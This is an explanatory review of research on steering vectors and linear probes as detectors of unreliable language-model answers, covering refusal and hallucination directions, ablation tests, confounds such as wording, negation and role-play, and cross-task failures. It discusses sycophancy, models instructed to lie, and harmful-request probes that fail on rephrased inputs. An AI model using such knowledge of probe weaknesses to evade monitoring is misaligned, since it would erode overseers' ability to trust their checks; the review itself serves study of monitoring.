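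The best-known evidence that a steering direction can also detect behaviour comes from work on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests and found that ablating this direction stopped models from refusing. The direction also separates the two kinds of request. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues test whether this result holds for two other behaviours.

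### Why the two abilities can come apart

In a made-up model, activations have three coordinates. "Spelling" measures how odd the name in a question looks, "novelty" measures how little the model has learned about the thing named, and "apology" measures how apologetic the conversation's tone is. Questions about invented places average 4 on spelling and novelty, while questions about real places average 0 on both. Apology averages 0 for both kinds of question. Within each kind, the coordinates vary independently with variance 1. The later layers do not use spelling, and the model declines to answer when novelty plus apology exceeds 2.

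| Direction | AUROC for invented places | Effect of adding it | Effect of ablating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 0.998 | None | None |
| Novelty | 0.998 | The model declines more questions | The model answers questions about invented places |
| Apology | 0.5 | The model declines more questions | Little |

Spelling and novelty are at right angles, yet each is an almost perfect detector. This is possible because two classes can differ in many ways at once, and a direction needs to capture only one of the differences. For a direction $w$, the separation in standard deviations is

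$$d'(w)=\frac{|w\cdot v|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

where $v$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. Spelling and novelty both have a $d'$ of 4, and apology has a $d'$ of 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can have a high $d'$, and some of them will be nearly perpendicular to one another.

The formula does not include what the later layers do with an activation, which determines whether a direction steers. Only experiments can show whether the same direction both steers and detects a behaviour in a real model.

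### One direction for output format, several for invented names

Galeone and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers each. They built several of their directions from the model's output weights, which form a matrix with one row per token. The model multiplies its final activation by this matrix to get each token's logit, the raw score it converts into a probability. Adding a token's row to the activation therefore raises that token's logit, and adding the difference between two rows favours the first token over the second.

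Output format was the positive case, where the same direction both steered and detected the behaviour. When a user asks for JSON, a structured data format, this model always wraps it in a code block that opens with three backticks, whereas clean JSON opens with a brace. Subtracting the row for the backticks from the row for the brace gives a format direction. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block from every reply in a set of simple arithmetic questions and left the answers correct, while 100 random directions had no effect. The projection score along the format direction also separated wrapped replies from clean ones.

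That success is partly expected, because near the end of the network, projecting onto the difference between two tokens' rows comes close to reading off which token the model is about to produce. A difference in means between runs with and without the code block was nearly perpendicular to the format direction, so the two ways of finding a direction disagreed even in this case.

Hallucination gave a different result. They asked 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic-regression probe at the last token of the prompt told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 1.000. They then compared three directions:

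- the difference in means between invented and real;
- a hand-picked detecting direction, which averages the rows of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracts those of confident ones such as "The" and "Paris";
- a hand-picked refusal direction, which averages the rows of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracts those of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

They report near-perfect detection with both the difference in means and the hand-picked detecting direction, although the two have a cosine of only 0.11. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02. The hand-picked detecting direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and the difference in means had a cosine of −0.06 with it. The refusal direction separated invented from real with an AUROC of only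 about 0.7.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting and acting are separate. Their evidence shows that several unrelated directions can detect the same property, but it supports the rest of their conclusion less clearly.

The AUROC of 0.7, for example, measures how well a refusal direction identifies invented names, not how well it detects refusal. Gemma made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented names. A score that predicted refusal perfectly would rank the other 30% above all the questions about real names and leave the 70% tied with them, which gives an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. So an AUROC of about 0.7 is compatible with a direction that both steers refusal and detects it very well.

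The cosine of 0.12 is also hard to interpret, because the hand-picked word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", and "It" has opposite signs in the two. If every token's row had the same length and were at right angles to the others, the overlap alone would give

$$\cos=\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4\times 0.5}}\approx 0.11$$

They used the same lists for all four models they compared, so the overlap may explain why the cosines all fell between 0.12 and 0.20. They attribute this consistency to pretraining. The overlap can't explain the value of −0.06, which involves a direction built without word lists, so the finding that detectors and the refusal direction are far from aligned still holds.

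It is also unclear whether the refusal direction steers better than the detecting one. Adding the hand-picked detecting direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% without causing any refusals on real questions. In a smaller test with 20 invented items, the model declined 12 without steering, 17 with the detecting direction, and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detecting one. In a test on 60 new invented items, steering with the detecting direction tilted 15° towards refusal raised the share that the model declined from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The tilt's contribution is unknown because there are no results for the untilted direction on the same items.

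Adding the difference in means steered the model the "wrong" way, making it decline less and fabricate more. They suggest that the vector captured differences in the structure of the prompts. Another possibility is that the average activation on questions about invented names is largely an average of states that lead to fabrication, because Gemma usually fabricates when it gets these questions. Adding the vector could well produce more fabrication for that reason. It would then steer towards the behaviour that accompanies invented names, as someone looking for a warning of fabrication would expect.

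The stimuli limit how far the detection result generalises. The AUROC of 1.000 on 100 questions could partly reflect invented-looking names such as Norlandia, and the length of the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. One attention head separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model also represents how familiar they are. The harder items, which had plausible names, were used only to test steering. Like the unanswerability score, a perfect detector here would flag Norlandia even when the model sensibly declines to answer.

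*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and steering. Steering along the directions of hallucination probes succeeded 0% of the time across architectures and model sizes. The paper's explanation is that the directions accompany the model's commitment to an answer but don't cause it. The gap can also depend on the layer. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), layers 12 and 16 of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at layer 12 and 75% at layer 16.

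### Detecting, steering and ablating as separate tests

A post on the LessWrong forum, *a necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026), treats ablation as a test in its own right. Its author studied refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four families of models, with directions from the difference in means and from logistic regression. Each direction went through three tests, which provide different kinds of evidence:

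- Detecting measures how well the projection score separates labelled activations. A high AUROC shows that the direction carries information related to the behaviour, but not that the model uses it.
- Steering subtracts larger and larger multiples of the direction and checks whether the behaviour becomes steadily rarer. Success shows that a push is enough to change the behaviour. A big push can do this by moving activations to places they never reach on ordinary inputs.
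- Ablating removes only what is already there. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the model was relying on that component.

In the made-up model, apology passes the steering test but fails the other two. According to the post, every direction steered behaviour and detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but ablation gave mixed results.

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the logistic-regression direction |
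| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 percentage points | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed in 3 of 4 saved versions of the model |

The Mistral result is puzzling because the post gives an AUROC of 0.49 for Mistral's difference-in-means direction, which contradicts the claim that everything detected refusal at 0.91 or above. If the direction can't detect refusal, it isn't evidence of a gap between detecting refusal and ablating it.

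The author explains the failures by confounds such as length or formality. Ablating the difference in means may remove mostly the confound and leave what the model uses largely intact. Such properties also tend to vary a lot within each set of prompts, which suggests a check. Find the direction $u$ along which activations vary most within the classes, remove the component of $v$ along it to get $v'$, and compute the cosine between $v$ and $v'$. With a single direction removed,

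$$\cos(v,v')=\sqrt{1-\cos^2(v,u)}$$

so the check measures how closely the difference in means lines up with the largest variation within the classes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $v$ is (3, 4) and the second coordinate varies most. Removing it leaves (3, 0), and the cosine is 0.6. This is a blunter version of the covariance correction $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which reduces the weight of high-variance directions instead of deleting one of them.

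For refusal in Gemma-2, the cosine between the original and corrected directions was 0.54. Ablating the corrected direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas ablating the original increased them by 3. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00, so the correction changed nothing. The paper therefore proposes using the plain difference in means when the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected direction otherwise, then ablating the chosen direction and checking that the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. Across 22 combinations, this procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases that had one and flagged the five that did not.

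That record is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 combinations. None of their cosines fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have done equally well, and only new data can show whether the gap is real. The author is least confident that the threshold will suit other behaviours. High variation within a class isn't always a confound, since some refusals may be more emphatic than others. In Llama-3, where the cosine for refusal was at least 0.92, the correction made ablation slightly less effective.

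This independent work covers two behaviours, and neither is giving wrong answers in general. Its distinction is still useful, because changing behaviour by pushing along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction. A failed ablation is also ambiguous, because later layers may rebuild what it removed, as the author notes, or the model may hold the same information along several directions and lose little when one is removed.

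### Does clearer separation go with better steering?

Another way to test the assumption is to check, across many behaviours, whether those that are easier to detect are also easier to steer. This requires a measure of steering success. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on two models and found that steering success was very uneven. They measured how steeply the difference in logits between the answer that shows a behaviour and the answer that doesn't rose as they increased the steering multiplier. In several datasets, steering moved nearly half of the inputs the wrong way. For some behaviours, the result depended heavily on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these labels when building the vectors. A vector's average effect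 is therefore a poor guide to its effect on individual inputs, which a detector has to judge.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in 36 of these datasets, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, he projected activations onto the steering vector and calculated $d'$, which measures how well the projections separate texts with the matching answer from texts with the opposite one. Within this set, behaviours with a higher $d'$ were significantly easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their inputs the wrong way.

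Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation between separation and steering (−0.045) across 50 behaviours, which ranged from sycophancy and hallucination to talking like a pirate. With 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so their results rule out a strong positive relation between their two measures but not a weak one.

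| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Output | Choice between two answers | Free text, scored by GPT-4.1 |
| Measure of separation | Difference between class averages, divided by the scatter | Difference between class averages |
| Measure of steering | Change in the logit difference | Average trait score of the steered text |
| Relation | Positive and significant | None found |

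The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose two behaviours both have class averages 5 units apart, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The raw separation is the same, but $d'$ is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so only the first could be detected well. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. When they built vectors from more examples, the raw difference between activations shrank while steering improved, which suggests that raw size is a poor measure.

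Their measures of steering also differ. An average trait score depends partly on how strongly the model shows the trait without steering, whereas Braun measured the change that steering caused.

His result is therefore more relevant to detectors, but it is limited because he calculated $d'$ on texts to which he had appended the answers, and on the same data that had produced the vectors. He also found that trained classifiers separated the classes without overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is little evidence about detection, because a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

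### Different vectors can steer the same way

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors would produce the same steering results. If so, a vector that reliably makes a model more truthful isn't necessarily the model's representation of truthfulness, and its projection score doesn't necessarily measure truthfulness.

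Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how a small change in an activation changes the logits. A small push along $v$ changes the logits by approximately $\alpha Jv$. Now suppose there is a direction $v_0$ that the later layers ignore, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. So does $v$ plus any other multiple of $v_0$, which makes infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

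In the made-up model, the later layers don't use spelling, so the apology direction, (0, 0, 1), and the mixed direction, (1, 0, 1), have exactly the same effect on whether the model declines. But the apology direction detects invented places with an AUROC of 0.5, and the mixed direction with an AUROC of 0.98. We could therefore know exactly how a vector steers the model and still not know how well it detects.

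It is less certain how far this applies to real models. The proof covers only small pushes and assumes that the same directions have no effect for every prompt. But $J$ changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86–94% of dimensions are inert, based on how little activations vary along them. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that these dimensions have no effect on the later layers' output.

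Their experiments support a weaker claim. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they built steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, then added random vectors perpendicular to them and scored the resulting text with ready-made classifiers. The added vectors changed the average scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did, so the later layers clearly responded to it.

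Two sentiment vectors for Llama, extracted by different methods, had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering with either one produced text with similar sentiment scores. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither had much effect on sentiment.

Braun's results better support the weaker claim that quite different vectors can steer about equally well on average. He built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt was clearly better for steering. On individual inputs, however, the effects of vectors from different kinds of prompt were sometimes weakly or even negatively correlated.

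### What a steering test adds to evidence of detection

A detector has to predict which answers are unreliable, and its performance on labelled answers is the direct evidence that it can. It doesn't need to measure a cause of the unreliability. In the made-up model, spelling is as good a detector as novelty, although it doesn't influence what the model does. An operator who only wants a warning can use either one, as long as the kind of inputs doesn't change.

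When the inputs change, a spelling detector raises false alarms on real places with unusual names and misses invented places with ordinary names. The later layers respond to novelty, so inputs that raise it tend to make the model decline, however the names are spelled. A causal link may therefore help a detector keep working on new inputs, because its connection with the behaviour depends less on coincidences in the data used to build it.

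That argument is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by taking causal and non-causal directions with equal AUROC and comparing them on new data. Lavi and colleagues come closest. They selected a direction for its steering effect, and it held up better than a trained probe on most new datasets. But they also computed the direction differently from the probe, so the selection may not be the reason.

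Causal links can change too. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A model may also produce the same wrong answer through several internal processes, and a detector that tracks only one will miss errors from the others, however strong its causal link. If two detectors perform equally well on labelled answers, it is reasonable to prefer the one that also passes an ablation test. Choosing a less accurate detector because it steers better would sacrifice known accuracy, and nobody has yet measured whether such a detector is more durable.

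## What else can a contrastive direction pick up?

A difference in means can include confounds such as length or tone along with unreliability. These confounds are easy to miss during development because a detector that mostly measures them can still do very well on held-out examples from the same two sets. It fails on new data where the confounds no longer correlate with unreliability.

### How a confound enters the vector

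Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of contributions from separate properties of the text, as the linear representation hypothesis implies:

$$h(x) = b + \sum_k a_k(x)\,d_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is how strongly text $x$ has property $k$, $d_k$ is that property's direction, $b$ is what all texts share, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

$$v \approx \sum_k \left(\bar a_k^{\,\text{unreliable}} - \bar a_k^{\,\text{reliable}}\right) d_k$$

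The shared part cancels, and so does any property with the same average in both sets. Every other property enters $v$ in proportion to its average difference. Using more prompts reduces the noise but not the contribution of unwanted properties. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow for this in their formal model of steering, which does not assume that a trait is statistically independent of the prompts that express it.

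For example, let the first coordinate of an activation measure unreliability and the second measure formality. Suppose the reliable answers average (0, 0) and the unreliable ones average (1, 3), perhaps because the researcher took them from a collection of official-sounding fabrications. Then $v$ = (1, 3), its length is $\sqrt{10}$ ≈ 3.16, and the threshold halfway between the two averages is about 1.58.

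| New answer | Activation | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable, formal | (1, 3) | 3.16 | Flagged |
| Unreliable, informal | (1, 0) | 0.32 | Missed |
| Reliable, formal | (0, 3) | 2.85 | Wrongly flagged |
| Reliable, informal | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed |

This direction mainly detects formality. If both coordinates vary independently with variance 1 in each class, the direction has an AUROC of 0.99 on answers like those used to compute it. On answers where the two classes are equally formal, its AUROC drops to 0.59, while the first coordinate alone would give 0.76.

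The covariance correction $\Sigma^{-1}v$ may improve the direction or make it worse. If formality varies widely within each set, with variance 9, the corrected direction is (1, 0.33), which is an improvement. But if formality varies little within each set, with variance 0.25, the corrected direction is (1, 12), which is worse. A trained probe has the same weakness, because it is fitted to separate the training data, and a perfectly consistent confound separates that data very well.

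### Wording, length and topic

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how much of a probe's success can come from wording. Their probes detect harmful requests rather than unreliable answers, but they classify the activation at the last token of the prompt, as is usual. The probes were trained on one collection of harmless instructions and one of harmful questions. They classified at least 98.8% of held-out examples correctly, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

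To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. It reached 84–100% accuracy on the original collections, and usually more than 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also responded to individual words, with a false-positive rate of 40–80% on harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

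Activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were enough for 94–98% accuracy on familiar data. The models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was harmful.

In the rephrasing test, GPT-4o's paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because they resembled the style of Alpaca, the harmless collection, since another OpenAI model wrote much of it. That similarity doesn't affect the false alarms on the requests that kept their structure, which are the strongest evidence that the probes relied on surface patterns. Wang and colleagues got similar results with three kinds of classifier. They did not test a plain difference in means, but any average difference in wording between the collections would contribute to it too.

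Data on wrong answers contain similar shortcuts. If most of the wrong answers are about medicine and most of the right ones are about geography, $v$ will include the difference between medicine and geography. It can also pick up differences between types of task, as in RAGTruth, a dataset of hallucinations in several kinds of writing task. Length is harder to treat as a mere shortcut, because a longer answer contains more claims that might be wrong. A detector that relies on length may work, but an operator could get the same warning by counting words.

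### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as truth probes on activations from LLaMA 30B. They used true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes did fairly well on statements without a "not", but adding one could make them fail. The ranges below cover three layers, and chance is about 50%.

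| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training added the plain versions of the test statements, along with negated statements about the other subject.

Accuracy below 50% means the probes tended to get negated statements backwards. To see how this can happen, suppose one coordinate is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second is +2 when the things mentioned belong together, like the Earth and orbiting the Sun, and −2 when they don't. In statements without negation, the two coordinates always have the same sign, so true statements sit at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). Subtracting false from true gives the direction (2, 4), and a high score along it is read as "true".

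"The Earth doesn't orbit Mars" is true, but its parts don't belong together, so its coordinates are (1, −2). Its dot product with (2, 4) is −6, so the detector classifies it as false. In this example, the detector gets every negated statement wrong. But if the data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second coordinate averages zero among both the true statements and the false ones. The difference in means is then (2, 0), and the detector classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

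Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training was far from balanced in this way. For the test on scientific facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements were negated. The modest results are therefore weak evidence of how well a balanced set would work, and Levinstein and Herrmann expect more negations to produce better probes.

### Falsehood on instruction and honest mistakes

Researchers can get plenty of unreliable text by telling a model to lie or make things up, and the text is easy to label because the instruction determines the label. Zou and colleagues derived their honesty direction by contrasting instructions of this kind. But a model following an instruction to fabricate may be in a quite different internal state from one that is mistaken.

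If a user tells a model to lie about the capital of Australia, the prompt contains that instruction, and the model may well retrieve "Canberra" before writing something else. A model that says "Sydney" by mistake has no such instruction in its prompt and may never have retrieved the right answer.

Suppose three coordinates represent an instruction to deceive, a conflict between the retrieved answer and the one given, and missing knowledge. If instructed lies average (1, 1, 0) and truthful answers average (0, 0, 0), then $v$ = (1, 1, 0). A mistake caused only by missing knowledge, at (0, 0, 1), has a projection score of zero, the same as the average truthful answer, so no threshold can separate the two.

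A detector of lies may also catch some unintended errors, since Zou and colleagues' score rose on some hallucinations, and a model that errs despite having the right knowledge might be in a similar state of conflict. But high accuracy on instructed lies doesn't measure how many unintended errors a detector will catch. The detector may also flag acceptable text, such as a liar's dialogue in a story the user asked for.

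### The role the model is playing

Instructions to deceive often ask the model to play someone deceitful, so the difference between the sets also includes the effect of the role. Roles have a large effect on activations. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots* describes research by Anthropic, the MATS research programme and the University of Oxford on 275 roles in three open models. The researchers found a main axis with roles close to the model's usual assistant character, such as adviser and tutor, at one end and ghosts, hermits and bards at the other. Models drifted along this axis during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI consciousness, but stayed in place while helping with code. If a reliability direction has a component along this axis, its score will drift during the therapy-like and philosophical conversations even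 if the answers remain as accurate as before.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) recomputed the vectors for various traits while the model played different characters. It found that the vectors changed, and that these changes were associated with differences in how well probes worked. If a detector is built on the default assistant and used with another character, resetting its threshold may therefore not be enough. It would be enough if the role added the same vector to every activation, because both averages would shift equally and their difference would stay the same.

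Truth directions raise a harder problem, because a role can change which statements the model asserts. A model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun may say the opposite when it plays Aristotle. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses linear truth probes to test whether role-play changes only the output or also what the model internally represents as true.

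Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, and gave them false statements that people believed at the time. The role raised the share of these statements that the models called true from 3–6% to 41–89%, and also shifted the truth probes' readings towards "true".

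Ghosh then ablated the truth directions to see whether the answers depended on them. This reduced the role's effect by only 0–13%. For example, if the role had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, ablation would have lowered it by at most about 8 percentage points. A second truth probe, at the position where the model answers, correlated with the answer at 0.82–0.94 but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. He found much the same when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute.

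Ghosh is "fairly confident" that the effect occurs in at least these four model families. He is less certain about the mechanism, but he thinks it is some other feature that the persona produces at the answer position. He tested only linear probes, and as with any failed ablation, the model may also encode the same information along other directions.

A direction that seems to measure truth may measure something closer to "what the current speaker would assert". The two match when the model answers as a well-informed assistant, which is the only case most truth datasets cover. They differ when an operator gives the model a character with false beliefs. This shift in the readings matters for a detector whatever its cause, because the character's false answers can get a low warning score. That does no harm if the user asked for a scholar from 1500, but if the user takes the answers as fact,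 the detector has missed the kind of error it should catch.

### Could any direction capture truth in general?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can be right about every sentence, however carefully someone chooses the training data. His argument adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Jansma asks what score a perfect truth probe would give to this sentence:

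"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

Call the sentence $\lambda$, and let $t(\lambda)$ be the probe's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. A correct probe outputs 1 exactly when the sentence is true, and the sentence is true exactly when the probe outputs 0:

$$t(\lambda)=1 \iff \lambda \text{ is true} \iff t(\lambda)=0$$

Either verdict leads to a contradiction, so no probe can be correct about this sentence. The argument applies equally to a large neural network that reads every layer at once, so despite the title, it isn't specific to directions.

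Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 solves only the simplest version of the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has truth value $x$, then $x = 1 - x$, so $x = ½$. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value. If its score were below 0.5, it would be fully true and its score would have to be 1, but if its score were 0.5 or more, it would be false and its score would have to be 0. Jansma notes that limiting the language to statements whose truth changes continuously with the score would prevent this, but the language could then no longer express precise claims about scores.

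He also tried it on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, built from a difference in means over 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores on paradoxical sentences showed no clear pattern. He presents this only as an illustration. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so a sentence that refers to itself isn't necessarily a problem. The contradiction arises only when a sentence's truth depends on how the probe classifies it.

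Some sentences about a probe's own output are hard to recognise. Two sentences can refer to each other's scores, and some sentences that seem to be only about numbers can describe a probe's output, because arithmetic can encode statements about computer programs. But most of the factual answers that people want to check, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", do not depend on a probe's output. Tarski showed that a richer language can define truth for a more limited one, so his theorem does not rule out a detector that is always right about capital cities.

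The argument therefore rules out a perfect detector for all of English, but it doesn't show how often an imperfect one will err on ordinary questions. Of the 36 ordinary sentences, Jansma's probe misclassified only ones about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". These involve no paradox, and a better probe might get them right.

### Designing the contrastive prompts

The most direct way to remove a confound is to build matched pairs, in which the two texts differ as little as possible except in the intended property. In the formality example, writing every reliable and unreliable answer in the same tone would make the second average difference zero, leaving $v$ = (1, 0).

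Matching contrastive pairs on one property can leave another unmatched or create a new confound. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" have the same length and grammar, but the first is far more common. Including common misconceptions and obscure truths would help separate truth from familiarity.

Pairing a statement with its negation matches the subject almost perfectly but guarantees that exactly one of the two contains a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann ran into this with contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It trains a probe without labels, by requiring that its outputs for a statement, $p^+$, and for the negation, $p^-$, add up to 1 and lie far apart. For each pair, training minimises

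$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

A probe that outputs 1 for every plain statement and 0 for every negated one reduces the loss of contrast-consistent search (CCS) to zero without any information about truth. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation should hide the difference between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann did this, but at the last layer their probe still gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04. It classified statements as true or false with about 55% accuracy. The probe was a small neural network, so it could probably use patterns that remain after the means are equal. The difference in means is zero on the same normalized data, so it could not have separated the groups.

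To study mistakes the model wasn't told to make, a researcher can ask it ordinary questions and sort its answers into right and wrong. The wrong answers will come mostly from harder questions, so difficulty is confounded with error. One solution is to sample several answers to each question and keep only the questions with both right and wrong answers, which matches the questions' topic and wording exactly. But this discards every question the model always gets wrong, including those where it confidently repeats the same error.

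Varying the templates reduces the effect of confounds, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as they vary independently of the label. For example, if the difference in formality between the two texts in a pair varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the average difference over 100 pairs will typically be only about 0.2 from zero. Varying the templates doesn't remove a difference that they all share. If they all instruct the model to lie, rewording the instruction 100 times doesn't remove the effect of being told to lie.

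A third option is to measure a known confound and project it out. The researcher takes formal and informal versions of equally reliable answers, computes the difference in means between them, scales it to length one to get $c$, and removes that component:

$$v' = v-(v\cdot c)\,c$$

With $v$ = (1, 3) and $c$ = (0, 1), this gives (1, 0), as intended. Removing formality works perfectly here because unreliability and formality are at right angles. If the direction of unreliability were (0.6, 0.8), removing formality would leave only (0.6, 0). With a variance of 1 along every direction, the AUROC on equally formal answers would then be 0.66 instead of 0.76. The estimate of $c$ can also contain its own confounds. If a role changes the reliability direction itself, as the work on personas suggests it might, subtracting one fixed vector won't make the detector work in every role.

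None of these methods can separate properties that always occur together in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers need statements they can label with confidence, so the true ones will also tend to be easy to verify, commonly believed or in the style of Wikipedia. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this ambiguity between "true" and "commonly believed" in their own data. Adding disputed or ambiguous statements could separate the two, but only if someone can label them correctly.

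## Do the scores still work on new tasks and changed models?

A detector that does well on held-out examples from its own dataset can fail on a new task in two ways. Its score may stop ranking unreliable answers above reliable ones, and then no threshold helps. Or the ranking may hold while the scores all shift up or down, so the old threshold flags too many or too few answers. Changing the model, such as by fine-tuning it, can cause either problem even when the questions stay the same.

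In an invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the threshold is 1.

| Case | Average score, unreliable | Average score, reliable | AUROC | Unreliable caught | Reliable wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| New task, ranking lost | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| New task, scores shifted | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 100% | 98% |
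| Same questions, fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 50% | 16% |

Moving the threshold to 4 completely fixes the shifted scores, but only a different direction can restore the lost ranking. In the last row, fine-tuning has rotated the difference between the two class averages by 60°, so only half of it still lies along the old direction. Extracting the direction again from the new model would bring the AUROC back to 0.92.

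### How pooling tasks can create an apparent success

Much of the evidence that detectors work on realistic text comes from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people annotated 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 prompts. The three tasks are answering everyday questions from supplied passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data (data-to-text). In one data-to-text example, the data list "no" for WiFi, but the model wrote that the business offers free WiFi.

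Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, which were descriptions of businesses, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others, regardless of content.

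For Llama-2 7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712 on the test set. ReDeEP, a leading detector that combines the model's attention to the supplied text with how strongly its stored knowledge changes the output, scored 0.733 at the token level and 0.746 on longer chunks. Two trained probes from earlier work scored 0.714 and 0.704. For Llama-2 13B, the rule scored 0.809 and token-level ReDeEP scored 0.818.

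The success disappears when the tasks are separate, as these AUROCs for Llama-2 7B show.

| Test responses | Task rule | ReDeEP, token level | Logistic-regression probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-to-text | 0.500 | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summaries | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three pooled | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.795 |

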